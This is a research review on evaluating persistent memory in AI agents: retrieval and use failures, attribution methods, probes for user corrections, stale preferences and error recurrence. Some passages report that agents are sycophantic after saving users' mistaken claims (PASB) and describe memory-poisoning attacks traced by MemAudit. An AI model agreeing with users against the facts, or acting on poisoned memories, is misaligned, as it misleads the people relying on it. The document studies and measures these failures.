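Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the request was worded too much like the stored fact. The results therefore describe a difficult kind of request and don't show how common such requests are in everyday use. When the researchers always kept a simple user profile in the context instead of searching for facts, the score rose to 68.8 per cent. This suggests keeping a few important facts, such as allergies, permanently in the context.

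Retrieval also failed in Continual-ARC, where logs showed that the right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell across the systems they tested when they turned questions into tasks, such as asking the agent to draft an email to the nutritionist instead of asking "Who is my current nutritionist?" In systems with a search step, most of the loss came from retrieval, because the agent had to work out what to search for. When the whole memory was in the prompt, the name was more often still available, but the model left it out of the email. Most of the faulty drafts looked complete, so a user might not notice the error.

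### In the context but not acted on

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, studied failures to use memory in conversations between users and fictional characters. Their system, MindMem, answered 82.6 per cent of direct questions about the past, but its replies drew on the relevant memory in only 59 per cent of 310 situations that called for it. A reply could count as drawing on memory without mentioning the past, for example by keeping a distance the user had asked for.

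The researchers examined 100 of MindMem's 127 failures. In 36, the relevant memory never reached the model that wrote the reply. In the other 64, the model received the memory but did not use it. The researchers chose the cases to cover different kinds of situation, so the 36 to 64 split is not an estimate for all the failures. But 64 is just over half of 127, so most of the failures were failures of use, even if retrieval caused all 27 unexamined failures.

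Even when given the correct memories, the model failed in 153 of the 310 situations, although it answered 96.7 per cent of the direct questions. Some of these failures may be grading errors, because a judge model scored the replies and its scores matched human scores only 80 per cent of the time in a sample of 60.

MindMem scored 59 per cent in these situations, while the model given the correct memories directly (oracle memory) scored 50.6 per cent, so oracle memory is not always an upper limit on performance. Along with memories, MindMem supplies an interpretation of what the user may need at that moment, which probably helped the model identify why a memory was relevant.

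Giving the model only the correct evidence can also make memory look easier to use than it is. In Zhu and colleagues' tests after 50 sessions, GPT-6 Luna failed to use clean evidence in at most 3 per cent of cases. When they mixed the same evidence into the text the model would normally see, the failure rate rose to 12 per cent with LightMem's memory and 20 per cent with Mem0's, but stayed at 2 per cent with raw conversation passages. An experimenter should therefore test the correct lesson both alone and among the usual retrieved items.

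Information can also stop influencing an agent partway through a task. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this "behavioral state decay". An agent reads a requirement, works on something else, and then breaks the requirement even though the text may still be in its context. In an airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, and the agent looked up the account and found a regular member, but later paid compensation based on the customer's claim.

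The researchers added a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, to monitor the agent's recent steps and keep notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts. Before each step, this model could send the agent a short reminder or send nothing. The notes lasted for one task, so they were not persistent memory between sessions, but the agent had the same problem of using the information available to it.

With reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6 to 45.9 per cent on 85 command-line tasks and from 55.0 to 61.8 per cent on 278 customer-service conversations. When Opus 4.6 was itself the agent, the gains were about 2.5 points on each. The researchers then varied what Sonnet received in the customer-service tasks, which cover airlines, retail and telecoms:

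| What Sonnet 4.5 received | Success, average of the three industries, % | Success, all conversations, % |
|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 57.5 | 55.0 |
| All the notes at every step | 61.5 | 58.6 |
| A reminder at every step | 63.5 | 61.5 |
| A reminder only when the second model chose to send one | 64.3 | 61.2 |
| Advice from the second model, which kept no notes | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| The ten best matches from Mem0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

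Wu and colleagues conclude that choosing when to remind the agent works best, but the evidence is thin. Constant reminders did 0.8 points worse than selective ones on one average and 0.3 points better on the other, a difference of one conversation. The selective design itself scores 61.2 per cent in this comparison and 61.8 per cent in the paper's main results, which is a larger difference than the 0.3-point gap. When shown all the notes at every step, the agent solved seven fewer conversations than with selective reminders, but that gap could also be chance.

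It's also unclear how much the notes contributed. With advice from Opus but no notes, Sonnet solved only one conversation fewer than with the full design. Much of the gain may come from having a second, stronger model check Sonnet's work.

The study suggests a simple test for a lesson that the agent receives at the start of a task and later ignores. The experimenter repeats the same lesson immediately before the relevant decision. If the agent then acts on it, the wording is adequate and the problem is its timing.

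### What a stronger model can repair

Upgrading the model is a tempting response to any memory failure, but it only improves the stages that the model carries out. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' figures for the percentage of early facts that two models answered correctly after 50 sessions:

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 8 | 94 |
| Notes that the model edits itself | 19 | 87 |
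| Search over the raw conversation | 58 | 62 |
| Latest session plus a short summary of older ones | 7 | 2 |

The stronger model was far better at reading a long history and at keeping its own notes. Using it made little difference when a separate search tool chose what the model saw, or when a word limit forced older facts out of the summary. For those two systems, improving the search tool or raising the word limit would be a better use of money than a stronger model.

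### Removing one memory at a time

Once an experimenter knows that a memory store changes behaviour, the next question is which items are responsible. In leave-one-out testing, the experimenter removes one item, runs the agent again and compares the results:

leave-one-out effect of item i = v(all items) − v(all items except i)

Here v is the success rate, or the rate of a chosen action, with a given set of items in memory. Testing n items takes n + 1 conditions.

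The method fails when items duplicate each other. In this invented example, lessons A and B give the same advice in different words:

| Lessons in memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.8 |
| B only | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Removing either lesson A or lesson B leaves success at 0.8 because the other is still there, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But if a developer deleted both as useless, success would fall to 0.2. Duplicates are common in agent memory because an agent that fails in the same way several times may write a similar lesson each time.

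Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this result by sharing the total gain among the items. The calculation adds the items one by one in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it arrives:

- If A comes before B, A raises success from 0.2 to 0.8, a contribution of 0.6, and B then adds nothing.
- If B comes before A, B contributes 0.6 and A adds nothing.

A's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. B's is also 0.3, and together they account for the whole gain of 0.6. For n items, the general formula is

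φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of items that excludes i, and |S| is the number of items in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the items in S come before i.

An exact calculation takes many runs because it needs the success rate for all 2ⁿ possible sets of n items. Ten items have 1,024 sets, so at 100 runs per set the experiment takes 102,400 runs, compared with 1,100 for leave-one-out. Twenty items have more than a million sets. A random sample of orders of the items gives an estimate with fewer runs, since each order needs at most n + 1 conditions.

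A Shapley value also hides how the items work together. Suppose A and B are two halves of a procedure, and success is 0.8 with both but 0.2 with either one alone. Each still gets a Shapley value of 0.3. Adding each item to an empty memory, as well as removing it from the full one, tells the two cases apart:

| Relationship between A and B | Effect of adding one to an empty memory | Effect of removing one from the full memory | Shapley value of each |
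|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A sensible place to start is to test the empty memory, the full memory, each item added alone to the empty memory, and each item removed alone from the full memory. This takes 2n + 2 conditions for n items, or 22 for ten. It can still miss lessons that matter as a group. If success requires any two of three lessons, adding one to the empty memory has no effect, and neither does removing one from the full memory. The experimenter can reduce this risk by grouping similar lessons and removing each group as a whole.

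Testing many items also produces false positives. With 100 runs per condition and a success rate near 0.8, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. In a store of 50 useless lessons, two or three would be expected to pass a test at the 0.05 threshold by chance. The experimenter should therefore retest the most promising items in new runs.

The result also depends on where the experimenter removes the item. If they delete it from the store and repeat the search, another item may take its place in the context, so the result combines the effects of losing one item and gaining another. Deleting the item from the retrieved text keeps the rest of the context the same. Estimates of influence inside the model, such as Integrated Gradients, need fewer runs but do not measure how the agent would behave without the item.

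### Methods for judging single memories

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes Causal Memory Intervention, which tests each candidate memory by adding it. The model answers a question without memory, with the candidate, and with an altered version of the candidate. The method keeps the candidate if it improves the answer and the altered version does no better.

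The test set, Causal-LoCoMo, has 87 questions based on LoCoMo conversations, and each question comes with a small store of useful, irrelevant and harmful memories. The method's average score was 0.846 out of 1, almost the same as the next two methods' scores of 0.845 and 0.839. Its advantage was that it selected none of the harmful memories, while those two methods selected more than half of them.

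That result depends on information a working agent would not have. The method used labels that identified the harmful memories, and it scored the trial answers against the known right answer. An experimenter diagnosing a failure often knows the right answer, so the comparison is more useful for diagnosis than in everyday operation.

The changes made to the memories were probably too mild to test whether their content mattered. Adding a useful memory raised the score by 0.307 on average, but altering the memory reduced that gain by only 0.027. The method also adds one memory at a time, so it can reject two memories that help only when used together.

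*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to decide whether to store a memory. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague, and the proposed memory is that the user is vegetarian. ConMem generates three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where applying it could do harm. A model answers each request with and without the memory. Judge models then assess which answer is better and whether the memory caused the difference, and ConMem combines their verdicts into a score.

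On 1,079 candidate memories, ConMem matched users' decisions about what to store 75.2 per cent of the time. Storing everything would have matched them 72.2 per cent of the time, because users wanted to keep most of the candidates. ConMem rejected only 39.3 per cent of the memories users did not want. An adapted version of MemoryBank, an older system, rejected 69.7 per cent of them, but it also rejected more of the memories users wanted to keep.

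ConMem was worst at recognising memories that would be applied in the wrong situation, rejecting 4 of 31. The invented requests may not have included the situations where those memories do harm. The method also needs at least 14 model calls for each candidate.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the judge that decides whether the memory caused the difference between two answers, accuracy fell to 55.1 per cent. This result is relevant to any paired comparison, because a single pair of answers can differ by chance. Generating each answer several times would check for this more directly.

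*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify which memories led to a harmful event after someone has planted malicious records in an agent's memory. It replays the event, leaving out one retrieved memory at a time, and measures how much the harm decreases. It combines this measurement with a score for how much each memory contradicts similar ones, then removes the most suspicious memories.

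With GPT-4o, removing the suspicious memories reduced the attacks' success rate from 70 to 0 per cent on question answering and from 83.3 to 0 per cent on a second set of tasks. Removing the same number of memories at random did not help. With a DeepSeek model, 10 per cent of the question-answering attacks still succeeded after the suspicious memories were removed.

The replay is a leave-one-out test and has the same limitation. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well when several memories support the same harmful behaviour, which is partly why they add the contradiction score. The method also needs a reliable way to score harm and a harmful event to replay, so it cannot find a bad memory that has not yet caused harm.

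### Replaying a decision from a saved state

Rerunning a long task from the start takes a lot of time and compute, and the runs may diverge before they reach the decision being studied. If the environment can be copied, the experimenter can save its state just before that decision and start every comparison from there.

When an action fails, *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) returns to a saved copy of the original state and tests up to four edited versions of the action. For example, if a database query for people aged at least 18 wrongly leaves out those who are exactly 18, the system tries a corrected query on the same data. It stores corrections that a test or other automatic checker confirms as improvements. With gpt-oss-120b, these memories raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 benchmarks.

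Pu and colleagues vary the action, but the same technique works for varying the memory. In the setup example, the experimenter would save the project folder and the conversation just before the agent's first test command. The agent would then continue from that point 50 times with the real lesson, 50 times with the placebo and 50 times with each suspect item removed in turn. Every run would start from the same files and history, so differences in earlier steps could not affect the comparison.

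This requires a state that the experimenter can copy exactly. A project folder or a test database usually qualifies, while a live website or a conversation with a real person does not. The saved history can also contain the effects of the memory being tested. If the lesson has already led the agent to write "I need to run setup first" in its plan, removing the lesson afterwards may change nothing. The experimenter should therefore save the state before the agent first receives the lesson, or run some comparisons from the beginning of the task.

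## Testing whether user corrections hold

People often correct an agent in passing and expect the correction to last. A user who says "Don't book work trips that leave before nine" expects the agent to follow this in later bookings without a reminder. Repeating the original request in a new session shows whether the agent has forgotten the correction, but not whether it applies the correction too narrowly or too broadly, or keeps following it after the user has changed their mind.

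### One correction and five probes

Suppose a travel assistant books a 6 a.m. flight to a client meeting in Oslo because it is the cheapest, and the user replies with the correction above. The experimenter ends the session and later gives the agent five test requests, or probes. In every probe the cheapest option leaves before nine, so the experimenter only has to record whether the agent books it.

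| Probe | Request in a later session | Right choice | What a wrong choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same case | The Oslo request, word for word | A later departure | The agent forgot the correction or never stored it |
| Reworded case | "I'm seeing the Oslo client on Friday afternoon, can you get me there?" | A later departure | Too narrow: the correction depends on the original wording |
| Related case | A train to a work conference in Gothenburg | A later departure | Too narrow: the correction covers only flights, or only Oslo |
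| Boundary case | A flight for a family holiday | The cheapest | Too broad: the agent dropped the limit to work trips |
| Change of mind | The Oslo request, after the user has said that early departures are fine again | The cheapest | The agent kept an expired correction |

An agent that ignores all corrections passes the last two probes, and an agent that avoids every early departure passes the first three. Averaging the five probes would give these agents 40 and 60 per cent without showing which probes each one failed, so each probe needs its own score.

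The boundary case works only if the correction has a clear limit. If the user had said "no more early flights", it would be unclear whether that included flights for a family holiday, and a careful agent might ask. The experimenter should record such questions separately from right and wrong bookings.

### Running the probes with and without the correction

1. Give the agent the original request until it makes the error, then copy the session at that point.
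2. Continue one copy with the real correction and the other with a placebo correction, such as a request to send confirmations as PDFs.
3. End both sessions and clear everything except the persistent memory.
4. Run each probe from a fresh copy of that memory, so that notes from one probe cannot affect the next.
5. Before the change-of-mind probe, add a session in which the user says that early departures are fine again. Do this in both conditions.

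If the experimenter copies the session after the error, both conditions contain the same mistake and the same record of it. The agent may write a different note each time, so the experimenter should repeat the first session as well as the probes. Running the same-case probe immediately and again after many unrelated sessions distinguishes a correction that the agent never stored from one that it stored and lost.

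The third step needs a short wait because some agents can keep updating their memory after they reply. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two such agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They waited 15 or 20 seconds before copying the saved files, then cleared the conversation, the agent's working notes, temporary tool results and caches. Without the wait, an experimenter could conclude that the agent had forgotten a correction it was still saving.

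The wording of the correction also matters. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives an example of a correction that looks like a casual remark: "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts." When Mao and colleagues presented the same claims in different ways, Hermes agents saved 23 per cent of those offered as opinions, 57 per cent of those framed as procedures, and 74 per cent of those written like notes to remember. OpenClaw saved 7 per cent of opinions and 77 per cent of procedures. A test that always begins its corrections with "From now on" would therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is with users who phrase corrections casually.

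These invented results show how to read the probes. The figures are the percentage of runs in which the agent books a departure before nine:

| Probe | Placebo correction | Real correction | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same case | 90 | 10 | −80 |
| Reworded case | 88 | 14 | −74 |
| Related case | 86 | 71 | −15 |
| Boundary case | 91 | 42 | −49 |
| Change of mind | 90 | 61 | −29 |

A perfect correction would produce large negative differences in the first three rows and no difference in the last two. This one is too narrow in some ways and too broad in others, which could happen if the agent saved "User dislikes early flights", a note that omits trains and isn't limited to work trips. In the last row, the withdrawn correction still changes 29 bookings in 100. That row is informative only because the correction worked in the first row, since an agent that had forgotten the correction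 would also book the early flight.

### Do corrections carry over to new cases?

Vahdat and Vaezipoor built DC-Bench to test whether user corrections hold. In each of its 71 scenarios, the agent receives corrections while working on one company and then answers a request about another. The agent works as a financial analyst or in customer support, and its tools return fixed results so that every memory system gets the same evidence. Some scenarios test exceptions, the limits of a correction, or changes over time. A judge model scores whether the agent complied, and a failed automatic check, such as a call to a forbidden source, reduces the score to zero.

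With Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, two systems that store facts, Mem0 and Zep, scored between 12 and 15 per cent. Two systems that store procedures, Agent Workflow Memory and Memp, scored between 34 and 49 per cent. A plain search over pieces of the earlier sessions did better than all four, at 55 per cent. The four systems probably did worse because they were built to extract facts or routines, and a correction can get lost in the extraction.

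The researchers' own system scored 95 per cent. It rewrites each correction as a short instruction, records the situation it applies to, and inserts it when the agent reaches that situation. The researchers report results for all five versions of the system on the same 71 scenarios, so the final design may be fitted to those scenarios. New scenarios from other researchers would be a fairer test.

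In an earlier version, the agent often ignored corrections in users' original words but reliably followed short orders. This fits the contrast between the vague lessons that Zhao and colleagues studied and the specific advice that Chen and colleagues tested.

A stored correction can also fail on a related case because the search misses it, as with the macaron request in InMind. For example, a rule about currency symbols shares almost no wording with a question about a company's revenue. Vahdat and Vaezipoor therefore supply formatting rules at the start of every task and search only for the other rules.

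### Memories applied where they do not belong

An agent can pass every boundary probe by ignoring its memory, so a test of overreach also needs cases where the memory should help. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, included both. They placed short lists of memories in the prompts of 18 models and asked 500 questions:

- 200 tested whether a memory from one part of the user's life distorted an answer about another.
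- 200 tested whether a stored belief made the model agree with the user when the question called for an objective answer.
- 100 needed the memory for a good answer.

In one case, the memory contains the user's belief that capitalism causes procrastination, and the user asks for help with a journal entry about a set of watercolours they can't bring themselves to use. A good answer would leave the politics out.

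The median failure rate was 53 per cent for memories from the wrong part of life, 97.8 per cent for stored beliefs, and 16.5 per cent for memories that should have helped. The first two figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. Under that rule, a model whose answers each failed independently 22 per cent of the time would have a failure rate of 53 per cent. But the memories did cause many of the failures. Giving each question another question's memories reduced failures involving memories from the wrong part of life by a factor of between 2 and 12.

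Stricter retrieval reduced both kinds of misuse but led to far more failures to use helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories that were at least 60 per cent similar to the question, failures caused by memories from the wrong part of the user's life fell from 50 per cent to zero, and failures caused by stored beliefs fell from 88 to 14 per cent. Failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, an increase that boundary probes alone would not have detected.

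Choosing a different model can reduce both kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.5 misapplied memories from another part of the user's life in 18 per cent of cases and missed helpful ones in 2 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 59 per cent for each. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test did not involve tools, so the rates may be quite different for current agents that act on a user's behalf.

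### Testing a lesson before keeping it

An agent could also run probes before it saves a lesson. Tang and colleagues built a method that writes each candidate lesson in four parts: when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check. It then compares the agent's performance with and without the lesson on 8 target cases where the lesson should help, 16 boundary cases and other likely counterexamples, and 16 archived cases that the agent could already solve.

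The method keeps a lesson if it meets three conditions:

- It raises the average score on the target cases by at least 0.03 out of 1.
- It fails on no more than 5 per cent of the boundary cases.
- It lowers the average score on the archived cases by no more than 0.01.

If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable kind of situation, the method narrows the conditions for using it and tests it once more. For the travel correction, it could add "for work trips".

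In one run, the method kept 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 helped enough on the target cases but failed one of the other tests. A developer who tested only on the target cases would have kept these too, nearly doubling the store, even though they failed on an average of 22.8 per cent of the boundary cases.

Removing the boundary cases from the method raised its failure rate on such cases from 5.0 to 18.6 per cent. Harmful lessons rose from 3.6 to 10.6 per cent of those it kept. Success on WebArena fell only from 39.8 to 37.4 per cent, so these failures would have been easy to miss by measuring only overall task success.

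Sixteen boundary cases are a small sample, so a lesson that passes all 16 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 17 per cent (one-sided 95 per cent bound). Testing each candidate also takes 80 runs if each case runs once with the lesson and once without. And the method needs an automatic check of success, which isn't possible for many user corrections. A script can check a departure time but not whether an email was "less stiff", as a user might ask.

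### When the user changes their mind

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that were right when the agent stored them and later became wrong. In a simulated stream of 160 tasks, repeated 50 times, the tool that worked changed partway through. After a full reversal, the success rate was 0.21 with a memory that only adds entries and 0.31 with no memory, which are the figures Bronsdon cites. In a similar stream in which a user's preferences changed, the corresponding rates were 0.138 and 0.837.

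The paper's own system, TEPA, files each entry under a topic, such as "departure time for work trips". When enough new evidence contradicts an entry, TEPA moves it to an archive that ordinary searches do not reach. TEPA scored 0.950 after the tool change, and a version that also tries out new entries before using them scored 0.872 after the preference change. Over the whole preference stream, though, that version scored within 0.002 of an agent with no memory, so it prevented the harm but added no measurable benefit.

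Fixed programs made the choices in these streams, so the figures show how much damage an outdated entry does to an agent that relies on it. A language model might notice the conflict and ignore the old entry. Zhou and colleagues give a condition that separates the two parts. Keeping outdated entries makes an agent worse than having no memory when

ξ × η > b

Here ξ is the probability that the system supplies the outdated entry, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of any current information in the memory. If a travel agent receives the old preference in 60 per cent of tasks and follows it in half of those, it loses 30 percentage points, and b must be at least that large to offset the loss.

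The researchers did use a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for questions about facts that had changed. The proportion of correct answers was 0.583 when every entry stayed active, and 0.890 with either TEPA or simple overwriting of the old value, so an explicit update may not need more than overwriting. Overwriting failed in the stream where the tool changed, scoring 0.210, because nobody announced the change and the system replaced an entry only after finding something that worked.

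The change-of-mind probe should therefore come in two forms. In one, the user says early departures are fine again. In the other, the user says nothing but keeps moving the agent's bookings to earlier flights. TEPA's remaining errors came mostly in the first few tasks after a change, so the experimenter should also count how many contradictions occur before the agent adapts. In a longer simulation, the experimenter can use a log of every change, like the one Uddin and colleagues generate for Memora, to identify exactly which preferences have expired.

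### When the agent saves what it should have questioned

An agent that saves whatever a user tells it will save mistaken corrections and passing opinions along with the useful ones. Mao and colleagues built the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB) to measure what happens after an agent saves these mistakes and opinions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the merits.

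PASB has 1,600 tasks, which combine 100 claims with four framings and four ways of spreading a claim over a conversation. In the first conversation, the user makes the claim over five turns, and the agent decides what to save. After the researchers clear everything but the saved files, the user asks three questions that don't restate the claim. A judge model scores whether the answers side with the claim, rely on it, present it as fact, or extend it.

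One user described bankruptcy as a strategic "reset button" for business owners. An OpenClaw agent saved this as part of the user's business background and philosophy. Answers to a later request for business advice should have covered the serious consequences of bankruptcy, but they got the worst possible score on all four measures. Across the benchmark, agents turned a user's claim into a stable preference, a fact or a procedure in 38.8 per cent of runs, and in 25.0 per cent the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user.

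An early version of the study, with 12 models, reported a failure rate of 45.0 per cent when the claim stayed in the first conversation and 71.9 per cent when the agent had saved it. The current version covers 16 models and reports rates of 35.6 and 68.1 per cent. Agents without a saved claim therefore still failed 35.6 per cent of the time. Many of the questions return to the same dispute, and a model may take the user's side without remembering anything. Memory's estimated contribution is the difference between the two current rates, 32.5 percentage points.

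Even that difference may overstate the effect of saving a note, because the agents chose what to save. An agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to agree with it later. Comparing only runs on the same task reduced the gap to 28.4 points, and comparing only runs with the same combination of model and framework reduced it to 25.3. Each combination attempted each task only once, so there are no saved and unsaved runs of the same agent on the same task to compare. Deleting the note from a copy of the memory and asking the questions again would give a cleaner estimate.

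The judge's reliability is also less certain than its agreement with human graders on 88 per cent of answers suggests, because scores within one point of each other counted as agreement. On the five-point scale, 2 is a pass and 3 is a failure, so the 88 per cent includes some answers where the judge and the human graders differed on whether the agent had failed.

In four model families, the latest generation did better than its predecessors, saving the claim in 10 to 30 per cent of runs compared with 18 to 62 per cent. The latest generation's failure rate was 16.8 per cent when the claim stayed in the conversation and 40.8 per cent after the model saved it.

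### Taking a claim back

Mao and colleagues then had the user correct the agent between the two conversations. They tested three kinds of correction on one model, MiniMax-M3, with two turns for each. The table gives the failure rate on later questions in the same subject area as the claim:

| What the user does | Hermes, % | OpenClaw, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| Takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
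| Asks the agent to correct or delete the saved note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Tells the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

Asking the agent to change the note worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. The differences look small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in only about 23 per cent of runs. Across all the questions, Hermes failed in 35.3 per cent of runs without a correction and in 30.0 per cent of runs where the agent had not saved the claim. Removing the influence of saved claims could therefore be expected to lower the failure rate by about 5.3 points, and two turns of note editing lowered it by 5.4.

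Yet 75.2 per cent of the saved claims were still in Hermes's notes after the editing, and 76.5 per cent in OpenClaw's. If the remaining claims did as much harm as before, deleting the other quarter would explain only about 1.3 of the 5.3 points gained in Hermes, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

The agent may have kept the claim but added that the user had withdrawn it. The researchers detected saved claims partly by looking for overlapping words, and "User no longer thinks bankruptcy is a reset button" shares most of its words with the original. The editing may also have made the agent more cautious about its notes in general, which would help explain why OpenClaw's failure rate fell to 30.9 per cent, below the 32.6 per cent for runs in which it had not saved the claim.

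An experimenter who searched the files for the old claim would have counted about three-quarters of these corrections as failures, although behaviour had returned to the level of agents that never saved the claim. An experimenter could also wrongly count a correction as a success when the claim has disappeared from the user profile but survives in a skill file, where it still affects the agent. Experimenters should therefore use the probes to judge whether a correction held. The files can then help explain the result, if the experimenter reads what the note now says about the claim. But if a user asks the agent to erase something private, any text left in the files is a failure, however well the agent behaves.

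Telling the agent to distrust every note gave the lowest failure rates, but it might also stop the agent from following good corrections. Strongly instructing the agent before the first conversation not to save the claim has a similar drawback. This instruction lowered Hermes's overall failure rate from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent, about as much as editing the notes afterwards. Mao and colleagues leave it to future work to test how much useful personalisation survives such interventions. The probes where a correction should apply would measure this.

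### Learning from simulated feedback

Testing hundreds of corrections with real people is slow, so most researchers have a language model play the user. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 20,000 cases from 11 existing datasets, covering general, legal and academic tasks in two languages. It divides the cases into training and test sets. The system under test answers the training cases, receives feedback that it can store, and then answers the test cases.

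The simulated user can give feedback by explaining what is wrong, pressing a "like" or "dislike" button, or doing something that only hints at satisfaction, such as copying the answer. For tasks with a known correct answer, a program scores the response and picks feedback from templates. For open-ended tasks, a model plays a person with a given background and level of expertise.

Ai and colleagues tested A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, mainly with the small model Qwen3-8B, and concluded that existing memory systems make poor use of feedback. A larger model might do better. The benchmark measures whether feedback improves average performance on new tasks, which resembles the related-case probe. A developer cannot tell from an average whether a system missed a correction or applied it where it did not belong.

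Later work moved closer to testing individual corrections. In *TellOnce* (2026), each of three simulated users has preferences with conditions and exceptions, and corrects a coding agent at most once more per question. The researchers then freeze the memory and give the agent new tasks without correcting it or answering its questions. One difficulty is that the feedback depends on each agent's behaviour, so an agent that makes more mistakes can receive more lessons. *LiveAsset* (2026) reports the average number of corrections per task, which helps reveal such differences.

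### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Ai and colleagues asked annotators to compare simulated feedback with human-written feedback. They either found the simulated version more human-like or disagreed about which was which. This shows that the simulated messages read naturally, but not that real users would correct the same mistakes or give the same amount of detail.

Simulated users usually know more about the agent's mistakes than real users would. In *LiveAsset*, the simulator receives a list of the requirements that the agent has met and missed, and turns some of the missed ones into a message. A check then ensures that the message covers the chosen requirements and adds no new ones. Real users overlook errors, complain without saying what they want, and sometimes correct something that was right. A memory system that does well with accurate, specific corrections may still store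 a lot of bad advice from real users.

Scores can also be misleading when the simulator takes its corrections from the same kind of checklist that later grades the agent, because the agent can raise its score by learning the checklist's criteria. Real users don't work from a checklist, and their standards can change from one week to the next.

Simulated users can be made more realistic if they miss some errors, complain vaguely and are occasionally wrong. It is more important to collect a smaller set of corrections from real users, with their permission, and check whether the same memory systems still perform best. Real users can also say which situations their corrections cover. If someone asked for no early work trips, the experimenter should ask them whether that includes a conference with a weekend of sightseeing before writing it as a boundary case.

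## Errors that recur after the lesson was recorded

Suppose a coding agent has saved the lesson "Run the setup script before the tests", and a week later it skips the script again. The memory may not be working, or this may be an occasional lapse by an agent that now runs the script nine times out of ten. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know how many chances the agent had to repeat the error, and how often it would have made it without the lesson.

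### Counting repeats and opportunities

The recurrence rate is the share of later opportunities for an already recorded error on which the agent makes it again:

recurrence rate = repeats of the recorded error / opportunities to repeat it

An opportunity is a later situation where the lesson applies and the agent could make the error. For the setup lesson, this is every session when the agent tests a project that needs setup. The experimenter should define opportunities without looking at what the agent did, because a search for failed sessions will find the repeats and miss the sessions that went well. Boundary cases don't count, since the lesson should not apply there.

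A count of repeated errors is misleading without the number of opportunities to make them. An agent that makes an error on 2 of 10 opportunities in March and 6 of 60 in April has improved, because its recurrence rate fell from 20 to 10 per cent.

Interpreting the recurrence rate also requires the error rate on the same opportunities without the lesson. In an invented example, an agent skips setup on 10 of 50 opportunities, a recurrence rate of 20 per cent. A copy with the same memory minus that lesson skips it on 22 of the 50, or 44 per cent. The lesson therefore prevents about 12 errors, although the user sees only the 10 that still occur.

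The agent's record before it saved the lesson is a poor substitute for a copy of the agent without the lesson. The agent saved the lesson because it had just failed, so some improvement would follow by chance, just as some tasks pass the second time when a developer reruns only the failed ones.

### Why success in every run matters

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent gets right in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share it gets right in all k. Both can measure recurrence if a run counts as right when the agent avoids the recorded error.

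If the agent has the same chance r of repeating the error in each run, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − rᵏ

pass^k = (1 − r)ᵏ

| Recurrence rate | Avoids the error at least once in three runs | Avoids it in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 72.9% |

Reducing the recurrence rate from 40 to 10 per cent barely changes pass@3 but more than triples pass^3. Pass^3 is also closer to what a user wants, because an agent that deletes the wrong files in two of three attempts has not learned the lesson.

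Tasks differ in difficulty, so the experimenter should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 36 per cent.

The number of tasks an agent solves at least once can be far higher than the number it solves every time. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B through the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 eight times. Before they added any lessons, it solved 66 tasks at least once but only 23 in all eight runs.

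### Self-Direction: training a lesson into extra weights

Kansal and colleagues built a method called Self-Direction to stop corrected mistakes from recurring. After a failure, the agent reviews the record of its attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. The system then uses these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be loaded or unloaded without changing the model. Building an adapter took about eight minutes on one graphics processor. Adapters are weights, so they are not persistent memory as defined earlier, but the study is one of few that follow the same mistakes over several later encounters.

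The researchers took 185 tasks that the agent had failed and gave each one to it three more times. GAIA consists of research questions, and Claw-Eval of office work with tools such as email and calendars. The table gives pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three encounters:

| Earlier failures | Plain retrying, % | Self-Direction, % |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (101) | 6.9 | 19.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (44) | 13.6 | 15.9 |
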